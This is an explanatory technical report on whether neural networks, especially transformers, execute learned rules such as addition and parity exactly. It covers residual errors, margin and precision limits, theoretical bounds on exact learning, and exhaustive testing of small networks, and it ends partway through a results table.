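# Do neural networks execute the rules they learn exactly? Evidence from their remaining errors

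## What it means for a network to execute a rule exactly

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps to bring the program's outputs closer to the correct ones on a stream of examples. A rule, in this report, is a procedure that determines one correct answer for every valid input, such as adding two numbers, counting the letters in a word or sorting a list. Recognising a cat in a photograph is not a rule in this sense, because no procedure settles the borderline cases. When a rule generates the training examples, such as pairs of numbers with their sums, the trained network often answers new cases correctly too, and in good conditions it gets only a few in a million wrong.

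A bug-free conventional program for addition is right on every pair of numbers it accepts. Training a network does not guarantee this. The mistakes that remain once a network is right on nearly all inputs are its residual errors, and they raise the question of whether it has learned the rule or something that only agrees with the rule most of the time. These errors also matter in practice. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) mentions tax law and insurance payouts as areas where people want conclusions that follow from stated rules, and where an answer that is usually right is not good enough.

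### From scores to answers

A network computes with continuous values. Its last step gives each possible answer a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose a network that adds single digits receives 2 + 5. It gives the answer 7 a score of 9.1, the answer 8 a score of 4.0, and every other answer a score below 4.0, so it outputs 7. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, which here is 9.1 − 4.0 = 5.1.

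The scores can be quite rough and the answer still exact. If a disturbance in the weights lowered the score for 7 from 9.1 to 5.0, the output would stay the same. The answer to 2 + 5 becomes wrong only when the margin falls below zero, and an answer of 8 would be just as wrong as an answer of 3. Continuous arithmetic therefore does not in itself prevent a network from executing a rule exactly. But the output doesn't reveal how wide the margin is, and a much smaller disturbance would overturn a correct answer with a thin margin.

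Training acts on a network's scores rather than directly on its answers. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add and subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Their networks had two or three layers. Training lowered the loss, a number that shrinks as the network gives more probability to each correct digit. The loss can keep falling as the network gives more probability to digits it already gets right, even if it corrects none of its wrong answers. A very low loss therefore shows that the network does well on average, but not that it makes no errors.

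### Every input, or nearly every input

Exactness is defined relative to a domain, the set of inputs on which the rule is supposed to hold, such as all pairs of five-digit numbers (with leading zeros allowed, as in 00042). A network executes a rule exactly on a domain if it gives the rule's answer on every input in it. A single input where the network gives a different answer is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

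Write r(x) for the rule's answer to an input x, and f(x) for the network's. The two ways of measuring error are then:

- average-case error: the probability that f(x) differs from r(x) when x comes from some stated distribution of inputs;
- worst-case error: the error on the input where the network does worst, which is 0 if f(x) = r(x) throughout the domain and 1 if there is any counterexample.

Ordinary training and ordinary test scores concern the average case. György and colleagues argue that reasoning tasks call for exact learning, which targets the worst case instead. They point out that the worst-case error equals the highest average-case error that any distribution over the domain could produce. For a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, this error is 1 if a counterexample exists, because some distribution puts all its weight on that counterexample, and 0 otherwise.

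This matters in practice because users' inputs do not come from the distribution used for testing. György and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others in which transformers solved simple reasoning problems perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but fell to chance level on examples from another distribution, even though no one had designed it to make them fail.

Five-digit addition shows how much room an excellent test score can leave. Each number can take 100,000 values, so there are 10^10 distinct questions. Quirke and colleagues tested each network on a million questions and speak of 99.999% accuracy when fewer than 10 go wrong; 29 of their 46 networks met that bar. Now take a network with an error rate of 10 per million. If that rate holds across the whole domain, the network is wrong on

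10^10 × 10/10^6 = 100,000 questions.

Many of the networks did better than the bar. Of the 16 that only add, nine made no mistakes in their million questions, but a random sample without errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in a million independent draws is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. (Quirke and colleagues report a slightly higher limit, 3.69 per million, because their interval splits the 5% between its two ends.) At 3 errors per million, a network could still make up to 30,000 mistakes on 10^10 questions.

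More sampling lowers the bound, but slowly. To get it below one wrong question in 10^10, a tester would need about 3 × 10^10 random questions without a failure, three times as many as the domain contains. Testing every question once would take less work, but this is infeasible for 15-digit numbers, which have 10^30 pairs.

### How errors can be distributed

Of two networks with the same error rate, one may make errors with no visible pattern while the other makes systematic errors on inputs that share some property. For example, the one-layer adding network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) could not reliably compute sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry passes through several columns whose digits sum to 9.

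Random tests can easily miss systematic errors. An early network in Quirke and colleagues' work failed at subtraction when the two numbers were identical, answering −000000 instead of +000000. Only one in a million six-digit questions has this form, so a random test of a million questions has a 37% chance of containing none, and a network with no other fault would get a nearly perfect score. Someone deliberately looking for unusual subtractions would probably try this one early. If a user relied on the network to check whether two balances cancel, it would be wrong every time the balances were equal.

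Errors may also show class bias, a lean towards particular answers regardless of the input. A network that judges whether a string contains an even or an odd number of 1s might be wrong once in a thousand strings and, when wrong, nearly always output "even". Quirke and colleagues describe a possible source of such bias in a network that both adds and subtracts. After reading only the first digit of a question, the network already computes something about the sign of the answer, because an 8 or a 9 makes a positive result more likely. This is a reasonable guess, but it is sometimes wrong. Unless a later step overrides it, the network's wrong answers will be positive too often.

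### Right tokens and right answers

Most networks that produce text or numbers output them as tokens, which are small units such as digits or pieces of words. For each token, the network scores the possible choices and outputs the one with the highest score. An answer is correct only if every token in it is correct, and sequence accuracy is the share of answers that meet this standard.

Sequence accuracy, the share of answers in which every token is right, can be much lower than accuracy per token. If each token is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten tokens of a ten-token answer are right with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. For a hundred tokens, the probability is about 37%. Under the same assumption, a sequence accuracy of 99% over ten tokens requires each token to be right about 99.9% of the time.

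Independence is often a poor assumption. A network that writes one token at a time takes its earlier tokens as input, so an early error may cause later ones, and a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. Quirke and colleagues describe a network that answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001, which has half of the digits right but is off by 100. When errors cluster in this way, sequence accuracy is higher than the independent calculation suggests. With ten tokens at 99% each, it can range from 90%, if no two errors ever fall in the same answer, to 99%, if they always occur together. Per-token accuracy alone therefore does not determine how many answers are correct.

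### Three questions about a rule-trained network

People who ask whether a network "really" adds may be asking whether it gives the same answers as the rule on the kinds of input it usually receives, whether it does so on every input in the domain, or whether it computes its answers by following the rule's steps.

A network can give a rule's answers on most inputs without executing the rule exactly. One six-digit addition network from Quirke and colleagues answered 999,998 of a million questions correctly. It can add by everyday standards, but its two errors prove that it does not execute addition exactly. Another network with the same design and random seed, but more training steps, made no errors on a million questions. This does not prove that it executes addition exactly, because it could still fail on questions outside the sample.

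Correct answers on every input do not show what method produced them. The clearest example is a lookup table. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with just four sentences, in which a or b stands in some relation to a or b. A list of the four covers the language completely, but it does not break the sentences into parts or explain why it contains all four rather than only three of them.

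A small network can't store the answer to every five-digit addition question, so it has to compute them. Quirke and colleagues note that their networks have about 10 million weights, while there are 10^10 possible questions, and that a training run covers at most 4 million examples, well under a tenth of a percent of the domain. The method taught in school starts with the units and passes carries to the left. Quirke and colleagues derived from their networks a different method, also exact, that runs from left to right. It marks a column as undecided when its digits sum to 9, until the columns further right determine whether a carry arrives. They contrast this method with the findings of Lindsey and others on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model from 2024, which added by combining remembered digit sums with an estimate of the total's rough size.

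Testing whether a network follows "the rule's own steps" requires a stated procedure and a look inside the network. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues for a similar distinction between systematic behaviour and systematic inner representations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked inside networks in this way. They trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of letters, and all ten were right on every list in a held-out test set. They then tested whether a formula that ties each letter to its position could replace the part of the network that encodes the list. Across the networks they studied, including large language models, such formulas left the behaviour largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the networks store which item goes where, much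 as a symbolic program would. It is weaker evidence about the steps that lead from the stored list to the answer, and behaviour that is largely unchanged could still include rare errors of the kind at issue here.

A network can also follow the right method and get a wrong answer. It might work through an arithmetic problem column by column, as taught in school, but choose the wrong digit in a column where two digits have nearly equal scores.

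The dispute over whether networks follow rules or only approximate them is much older than these experiments. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity, the fact that a person who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They held that a system that builds both sentences from the same parts has this property by default, whereas a network could just as well have one capacity without the other. At best, they said, networks might be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs. Smolensky replied in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that hard rules describe what a network achieves under ideal conditions, while the actual process weighs many soft constraints against one another. His example was a network for simple electric circuits that always obeys Ohm's law if the problem is well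 posed and time is unlimited, but may break it otherwise. Researchers still disagree. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the gap between networks and people smaller than ever and adds that people, too, are imperfect at applying rules to new combinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider the 1988 challenge unmet, and think even flawless behaviour would not meet it, because it asked for an explanation of systematicity. They also found many errors in a network that Lake and Baroni had presented in 2023 as perfectly systematic at translating made-up words into rows of coloured discs. Of 100 randomly generated word strings, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. These results come from one small network and one training method, and nobody has yet given people the same new strings. Still,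 the failures follow a pattern that chance would not produce. The network could learn a word for repeating a disc between two and eight times, the range in its training data, but not one for repeating it once or nine times.

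## Which rules networks can represent and learn without error

A trained network may keep making errors because it cannot represent the rule, meaning that no setting of its weights gives the rule's answer on every input. Or such a setting may exist, but training failed to find it. Theorists have studied both possibilities, and their main test case for transformers is parity, the rule that determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Parity is a hard test because changing any single bit changes the answer.

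### How attention blurs as inputs grow

A transformer reads its input as a row of positions, one per token, and processes them in layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position collect information from the others, and a small feed-forward network then transforms what each position has collected. The attention step consists of one or more heads. A head gives each position a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values stored at the positions. The usual conversion is softmax. For scores a₁, …, aₙ, position k gets the weight

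exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)).

Softmax gives every position some weight because an exponential is never zero. This hardly matters on short inputs. If a head should read only one of n positions and scores it 5 points above all the others, that position's weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 91% among 16 positions, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this blurring is unavoidable if the scores stay between two fixed limits m and M however long the input gets, since no weight can then exceed e^(M−m)/n. The paper also shows that a head trained on sets of at most 16 items spread its weight almost evenly over much larger sets.

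Blurring can cause errors even on a trivial rule. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) trained small transformers to tell whether a string starts with a 1. Those trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. For a simplified network of this kind with an input of n positions, they calculated that the other positions can together outweigh the first if its lead in attention score is no more than log(n − 1). A lead large enough for the training lengths can therefore be too small for longer strings. They fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by log n, so that the lead grows with the input length, and networks trained this way made no errors on 1,000-bit strings.

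### Parity with a vanishing margin

Focusing attention more sharply on one position does not solve parity, which depends on every bit. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, first considered hard attention, an idealised version in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. For any such network, Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the input bits so that they draw the highest scores. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the other bits, however long the string. Flipping a bit that the output does not depend on still changes the parity, so the network must get some strings wrong, whatever its weights. Practical transformers, however, use softmax because gradient-based training does not work with hard attention.

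Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the network's final values by at most a constant divided by n. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, so on long strings the scores for "even" and "odd" must be close together, and the loss approaches that of random guessing. This limits the gap between the scores, but it doesn't settle whether the correct answer can always score higher. Hahn noted that equally strong impossibility results for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

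In fact the answers can all be right. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at any length. Write k for the number of 1s in the string and n for the number of positions, including a start marker at position 0. The network works like this:

1. In the first layer, a head gives all positions equal weight and so computes the average of the bits, k/n.
2. The feed-forward network at each position i compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the position encoding (the numbers that mark where a token stands). It outputs 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
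3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their results is a number s, which is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For the string 10110, k is 3, so the network marks position 3, and s is positive because 3 is odd. When n is even, the size of s is 2·tanh(c)/n², where the constant c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. Because tanh(c) is below 1, s is smaller than two millionths at n = 1,000. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors, but its loss rose towards 1 bit per string, the value for guessing, as the strings got longer.

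With a margin this thin, the precision of the arithmetic matters. The network answers "odd" if its output probability is above 1/2, and for small s this probability is about 1/2 + s/4. Suppose the network stores it in the common 16-bit floating-point format, where the next value above 1/2 is 1/2 + 1/2048. From n = 46 on, s/4 is less than half of that step, so the probability rounds to exactly 1/2 and the network answers "even" to every string. All its errors then fall on odd strings, and this extreme class bias comes from rounding alone. Checking the sign of s directly would let the network handle longer strings, but the first layer also has to store k/n, and the 16-bit format has only 1,024 values from 1/2 up to 1. Once n passes about 2,048, two neighbouring counts round to the same value, so the network gives the same answer for an odd count and an even one. A fixed number format therefore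 limits the length of the strings that such a construction can handle.

Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the values at each position to a common spread, can widen the margin. Chiang and Cholak proved that it can bring the loss as close to zero as desired at every length. But their proof applies only without the small constant that implementations add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the loss again rose with length.

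Later work kept the margin wide without layer normalization. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer softmax construction whose position encodings grow with the position, so the attention scores are unbounded. On long strings, one head scores position k above every other position by an amount of order n⁶, and the resulting signal comes within 0.1 of +1 or −1 instead of shrinking. The construction also has fewer unusual features than earlier ones. Chiang and Cholak's encoding, i/n, depends on the total length of the input, which a network that reads from left to right does not have at the early positions. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) had removed that dependence with three layers, but only for networks in which every position attends to all the others, and without a bound on how fast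 the encoding grows. The 2026 encoding has such a bound, but one of its entries is still i¹⁰, which exceeds the largest 16-bit floating-point number at position 4 and the largest 32-bit one a little beyond position 7,100.

### Why training tends to miss parity

These constructions show that weights for parity exist, but Chiang and Cholak failed to train transformers on parity with every setting they tried. Their hand-built solution suggests why. When they varied only the weight that computes k/n around its correct value of 1, the loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent, which follows the local slope of the loss, would have trouble returning to that value after even a small displacement.

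Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility extends beyond one construction. They measure a rule's average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. Parity has the highest possible value, n. The first-bit rule has 1, and majority (are more than half of the bits 1?) has about √n. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used the same measure to prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, because the average sensitivity of such a transformer can grow only slightly faster than √n.

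Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers transformers that use layer normalization, are wide enough for their depth, and answer +1 or −1. If the weights of such a transformer shift by a tiny random amount, the mean squared change in its output on sufficiently long inputs is at least about the rule's average sensitivity divided by the input length. For parity this bound is 1, the same change as if every answer became 0. For majority and the first-bit rule, the bound tends to 0 as inputs get longer. A training run that ends slightly away from a perfect parity solution will therefore fail on long enough strings, even if the perfect solution is right at every length.

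Hahn and Rofin trained each transformer on strings of a single length between 4 and 30, with ten runs for each rule and length, and then added small random noise to the weights. For parity, the damage from the noise grew steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Many parity runs succeeded, and one analysis uses 39 successful runs at length 25. The failures Chiang and Cholak reported therefore do not mean that transformers can never learn parity on short strings.

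In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random rules for 10-bit strings, trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had them label all 1,024. Errors were expected, because a random rule's missing answers can't be predicted from the others. But the functions that the networks computed also had lower average sensitivity than the true rules, and it fell further with less training data. When several rules fit the data, training seems to favour those whose answers change little between neighbouring strings. This suggests looking for residual errors at inputs where the rule's answer differs from its answers for neighbouring strings.

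The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs and gives no figure for a specific length such as 30 or 1,000. It describes the loss around a finished solution, which is only indirect evidence about where training goes. It also assumes that every position can attend to the whole input, whereas in most language models a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The theorem does not cover the four-layer construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, because that construction has no layer normalization and uses position encodings without a limit.

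The theorem is also less of an obstacle when a network can answer in several steps. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity per step then stays bounded, and in their experiment the solution was still robust to noise at lengths around 300. Language models that write out intermediate steps can do the same. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, work this way by design, and earlier experiments found that they learn parity easily and continue to compute it on longer strings.

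### What the examples leave undecided

Even if a network can represent a rule and training could reach it, the examples may fit several rules at once. György and colleagues base much of their case for exact learning on this problem. Let ℓ(x, θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ on input x, taken here as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Statistical learning aims at a small average-case error, which is the expected loss over a distribution μ:

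L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)], with x drawn from μ.

Exact learning aims at a small worst-case error, which is the supremum, or largest value, of the loss over the domain:

L*(θ) = sup over x of ℓ(x, θ).

L* is also the highest expected loss that any distribution could produce, because an average can't exceed its largest value, and a distribution that always produces the worst input reaches that value.

The two objectives can require very different amounts of data. György and colleagues show this with linear classifiers, which add up weighted input bits and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For inputs of d bits, a number of random examples roughly proportional to d² brings the expected loss below 1/d, whatever the distribution. The d bits can be read as two binary numbers, LEFT and RIGHT, of d/2 bits each. One rule outputs 1 if LEFT ≥ RIGHT, and another outputs 1 only if LEFT > RIGHT. Both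 are linear classifiers, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on for the bits of LEFT and the negatives of those weights for the bits of RIGHT. On uniformly random bits, both output 1 about half of the time, and they disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which has probability 2^(−d/2).

Their lower bound applies to any two candidate rules that disagree on a random example with probability p. Given n examples, with n less than 1/(2p), every learning method fails on at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4. The chance that none of the n examples falls where the rules disagree is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np and therefore at least 1/2. When this happens, both rules produce the same training set, so the method returns the same classifier for both, which is wrong for at least one of them. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1/2, so the larger one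 is at least 1/4. For a pair of 32-bit numbers, p is 2^(−32) and the bound is 2^31, or about 2.1 billion examples.

The bound guarantees failure on only one of the two rules, so a method biased towards ≥ could still learn that rule quickly. György and colleagues rule this out for methods without such a bias. A transformer with random initial weights treats the tokens 0 and 1 alike, and also the two answers in a yes-or-no task. Swapping 0s and 1s in all inputs turns the rule LEFT ≥ RIGHT into LEFT ≤ RIGHT, and swapping the answers too turns it into LEFT > RIGHT. Training therefore favours neither ≥ nor >, so the bound applies to each of them.

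The result is less discouraging in practice than it sounds, because a network that learned > in place of ≥ would be wrong on only one in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. The bound also depends on how the examples are sampled. If a tenth of the training pairs were equal numbers, the bound would fall to five examples for these two rules. However, someone has to think of adding those pairs, and the early subtraction network failed on pairs of identical numbers.

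György and colleagues also prove that a carefully chosen set of at most 2d + 2 examples, or 130 for two 32-bit numbers, is enough for a maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the examples. They expect the same set to work poorly for a neural network, and computing a minimal set for a more powerful learner may be infeasible. They also cite an experiment in which Van den Broeck set a transformer's weights to solve a logic task exactly, but ordinary training on instances of that task could then make it inexact. They attribute this to the usual loss, which pulls the weights towards wide margins on the training examples, although the weights with the widest margins may be wrong elsewhere.

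Changing the task helped more. György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on small logic puzzles, each consisting of facts, if-then rules and a question. When the training data included step-by-step derivations, accuracy was 100% on test puzzles from the same generator and 99.9% on puzzles from a different one. The network did far worse when trained on questions and answers alone, but even with derivations, its errors on the second set of puzzles show that it does not execute the rule exactly.

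György and colleagues answer several objections to making exactness the goal. One is that the present approach works, since ever larger models trained against ever more benchmarks may stop making embarrassing mistakes and might even become exact. They accept that this could happen, but argue that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable where they could be catastrophic, and that this matters more as people let models act on their own. Their reply depends on how much harm mistakes could do and not on their theorem, which leaves open whether large-scale training with well-chosen data could produce a model that correctly answers every question anyone will actually ask.

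Another objection is that nobody could confirm success, since checking a network that compares two m-bit numbers might require testing all 2^(2m) inputs. György and colleagues point to formal verification and deliberate searches for failures, and add that a goal can be worth pursuing even if success is hard to confirm.

Critics could also leave the exact part to conventional software. In AlphaZero, which plays board games, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, a network guides a search and a symbolic program enforces the rules, so a bad suggestion wastes time but does not produce a wrong result. György and colleagues agree that this works when problems come in symbolic form. If a network must first translate the problem from ordinary language, the translation must also be flawless. One 2025 system they cite was correct on 76% of cases like its training data and 46% of others.

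### A theorem in the other direction

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient descent can learn binary addition and multiplication exactly from very few examples. The proof also covers rearranging bits and a one-instruction computer language that can express any program. The networks learn the single steps of an algorithm rather than its final results.

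The method represents the state of a calculation as a string of bits and divides it into small blocks. A template specifies what to write when a block contains a certain pattern. For addition, each column of digits has one block for its two digits and one for its carry. If the digits are 1 and 1, the matching template writes 0 and sets the carry. If a carry is set, another template passes it to the next column. In each round, all matching templates apply at once, and adding two ℓ-bit numbers takes at most 2ℓ rounds. Adding 10 and 11 (two and three in binary) takes one round. The right column gives 1, the left column gives 0 and a carry, and the result is 101, or five.

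Each training example contains a single template, with all other blocks empty. During a calculation many blocks are full at once, so the network receives combinations that were not in its training set. For 10-bit addition, there are 40 training examples and 4^10 (1,048,576) possible pairs of numbers. In general, ℓ-bit addition has 4ℓ training examples and 4^ℓ possible pairs, so the training set grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

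To prove that the network handles these combinations, Back de Luca and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose hidden layer is infinitely wide. In this limit a function known as the neural tangent kernel describes the outcome of training. The trained network's output on a given input follows a normal distribution, with the randomness coming from the initial weights, and its mean is a weighted sum of the training answers. Because they encode the templates as mutually perpendicular vectors, only two different weights occur in this sum. Templates that match the input have a positive weight w₁, and all others have a weight w₀ that is zero or negative. If the correct output bit is 0, no matching template contributes to it, and the mean is at most 0. If the correct bit is 1, exactly one matching template contributes, and the mean is

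w₁ + u·w₀,

where u is the number of non-matching templates that would also set this bit. The sign is right as long as u stays below −w₁/w₀. The theorem has to assume this condition, but it holds for all four tasks. For addition, the ratio is at least 4 and u is at most 1.

A single trained network's output still deviates randomly from the mean. The method therefore averages the outputs of many independently trained networks and rounds each bit to 0 or 1 after every iteration. For addition and multiplication, the number of networks needed to get every answer right with high probability grows no faster than ℓ².

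This theorem is compatible with the lower bound of György and colleagues, which applies to learning from random examples of a rule's final answers. Here the designer supplies every elementary step, in an encoding that keeps the steps from interfering, and a conventional loop feeds each output back in as the next input. Much of the algorithm is therefore in place before training starts. The theorem still refutes the claim that gradient descent can only approximate a discrete rule.

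The theorem's setting is far from that of an ordinary trained network, which has finite width and seldom gets its training data as isolated steps. Back de Luca and colleagues trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only for rearranging bits. For addition and multiplication, they checked the formula for the mean on random instances. The theorem also doesn't provide length generalization, because longer numbers need a larger input layer and a new training run.

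### An algorithm built by hand and learned in part

*Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) compares a hand-built network with trained ones on an algorithm that estimates from data which variables influence which others. The algorithm repeatedly updates a table of connection strengths and a multiplier that controls the penalty for circular chains of influence. Roy and Karmakar worked out weights that make a transformer block perform one update exactly in real arithmetic. The same weights work for any number of variables up to a chosen maximum. The block uses neither softmax nor layer normalization, so the blurring described above does not arise.

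In 254 test cases, the block's results differed from a separate program's by a relative error of at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the table and about 10⁻¹³ for the multiplier, which is the scale of rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic. In one further case the numbers overflowed. Exact execution also reproduces the algorithm's mistakes. On seven published benchmark networks of causes and effects, replaying the block's arithmetic gave the same graphs as the original program, including the wrong connections.

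The results are continuous quantities, so "exact" here means exact up to rounding, and small errors can accumulate. In a case Roy and Karmakar describe, an error of ε in the multiplier at each step adds up to Lε after L steps because the algorithm never corrects it. The binary method of Back de Luca and colleagues avoids this accumulation by rounding to 0 or 1 after every round, which removes small enough errors.

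Roy and Karmakar then trained attention networks to perform the same update for five variables. They measured the error relative to the size of the update, so that a perfect network would score 0 and one that copied its input would score about 1. After training on 2,460 updates, networks with softmax attention scored 0.94 and those with linear attention scored 0.98. With 24,600 updates and more passes through the data, the softmax networks improved to 0.67. These networks scored 1.56 on ten variables, which is worse than copying the input.

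The trained networks had fewer layers than the hand-built block and lacked its components for multiplying pairs of values, so they may have been unable to represent the update at all. The comparison therefore does not separate what a network can learn from what it can represent. Nobody has yet shown whether gradient descent can find an exact solution in the full architecture. Roy and Karmakar suggest starting a training run from the hand-built weights as one way to investigate.

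## Small networks tested on every possible input

If a rule has few enough valid inputs, a tester can run the network on all of them instead of estimating its error rate from a sample. This either confirms that the network executes the rule exactly or finds every mistake.

### What fits into an exhaustive test

Modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, has few enough possible inputs to test them all. In the version in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder of their sum after division by 97. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs. Training uses 1,882 of them and testing uses the other 7,527, so a network with no errors on either set executes the rule exactly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that achieve this in a two-layer network and reports that ordinary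 training approximately finds them.

Other small networks are almost, but not perfectly, accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and ran them on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs. The average accuracy was 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. Four numbers was the longest input they could check this way. Each additional number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, so there are about a billion lists of five numbers and about 10³⁶ lists of twenty.

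Sometimes a network's design lets a small number of tests cover an unlimited number of inputs. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell is dead in the next step. A convolutional network repeats the same calculation at every cell. If that calculation uses only the cell and its eight neighbours, it has just 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, and a network that is right on all of them is right on boards of any size.

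In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), Springer and Kenyon trained the smallest network that can represent the game's rule 64 times and succeeded three times. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, succeeded in all 128 runs after giving the units a quadratic response with adjustable coefficients, which suits a rule that requires neither too few nor too many neighbours. They counted a run as successful if the network made no mistakes on 304 boards of 32 × 32 cells. Most of those boards come from running the game, which rarely produces very crowded patterns, so a network might pass without encountering all 512 possible 3 × 3 patterns. Testing those patterns directly would have been conclusive and taken less computation.

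For the same rule, a network that reads the whole board at once has far too many possible inputs to test them all. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes LifeGPT, a transformer that predicted 109 of 110 test boards of 32 × 32 cells perfectly. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such boards, and a transformer's design does not force it to treat every neighbourhood alike.

### Why a smaller test is a poor substitute

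In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) examined whether testing a network on a large sample, or on a short list of well-chosen inputs, works nearly as well as testing it on every input. They trained 150 transformers each for numbers of 8, 10 and 12 bits to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. Every network first passed two checks without error, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, the network had to accept the correct sum and reject every sum that differed from it in one bit.

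They then ran the same kind of check on all the held-out pairs, a quarter of the total. One of the 8-bit networks, ten of the 10-bit networks and 44 of the 12-bit networks made mistakes. The faulty 12-bit networks had a median of 15.5 errors among almost 59 million questions.

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks failed on the same question, so exposing all ten takes at least ten questions. Someone who doesn't know where the errors are would need 3,010,601 random questions, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

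A theorem in the same paper shows why there may be no short list of test questions that can certify a network. Any t input bits can form 2ᵗ patterns. For each pattern, adding one attention head and six values per position is enough to build an altered network whose output differs from the original's only on inputs containing that pattern. Each test question contains just one of the patterns, so it can detect at most one of these altered networks, and ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ questions. The theorem assumes an idealised form of attention and covers every network that the slightly larger design could express. Training may seldom produce such altered networks, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier.

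### Transformers that convert to Python code

Testing a network on every possible input finds all its errors but doesn't explain them. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a restricted transformer whose learned computation can be converted to Python code that people can read and run. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, used this design to study how trained programs fail.

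The restrictions apply to each part of the network:

- Each position stores separate named variables. A variable is either a category, such as the token 4, or a number, such as a count.
- An attention head follows a matching rule, such as "select the positions that hold the same token". One type of head copies a value from a selected position, and another adds up the values at all selected positions, which allows it to count.
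- The feed-forward part is a lookup table that turns a position's variables into a new category.
- A final classifier scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from all the variables.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a discrete choice, such as which variable a head reads, in small steps. Training therefore begins with a weighted mixture of the options for each choice and gradually sharpens it until one option dominates. At the end, the strongest option replaces each mixture, and only the classifier keeps continuous weights.

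Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 of these networks, one for each combination of nine tasks, 48 sizes and five random seeds. The inputs were short, with at most seven symbols for the histogram task and one- or two-digit numbers for addition. The table shows the best baseline network for each task.

| Task | Required answer | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | how often each value occurs in the input | 100.00% | 100.00% |
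| Sorting | the values in ascending order | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | the values in reverse order | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Dyck 1 | whether the brackets so far are balanced, incomplete or invalid | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Dyck 2 | the same with two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
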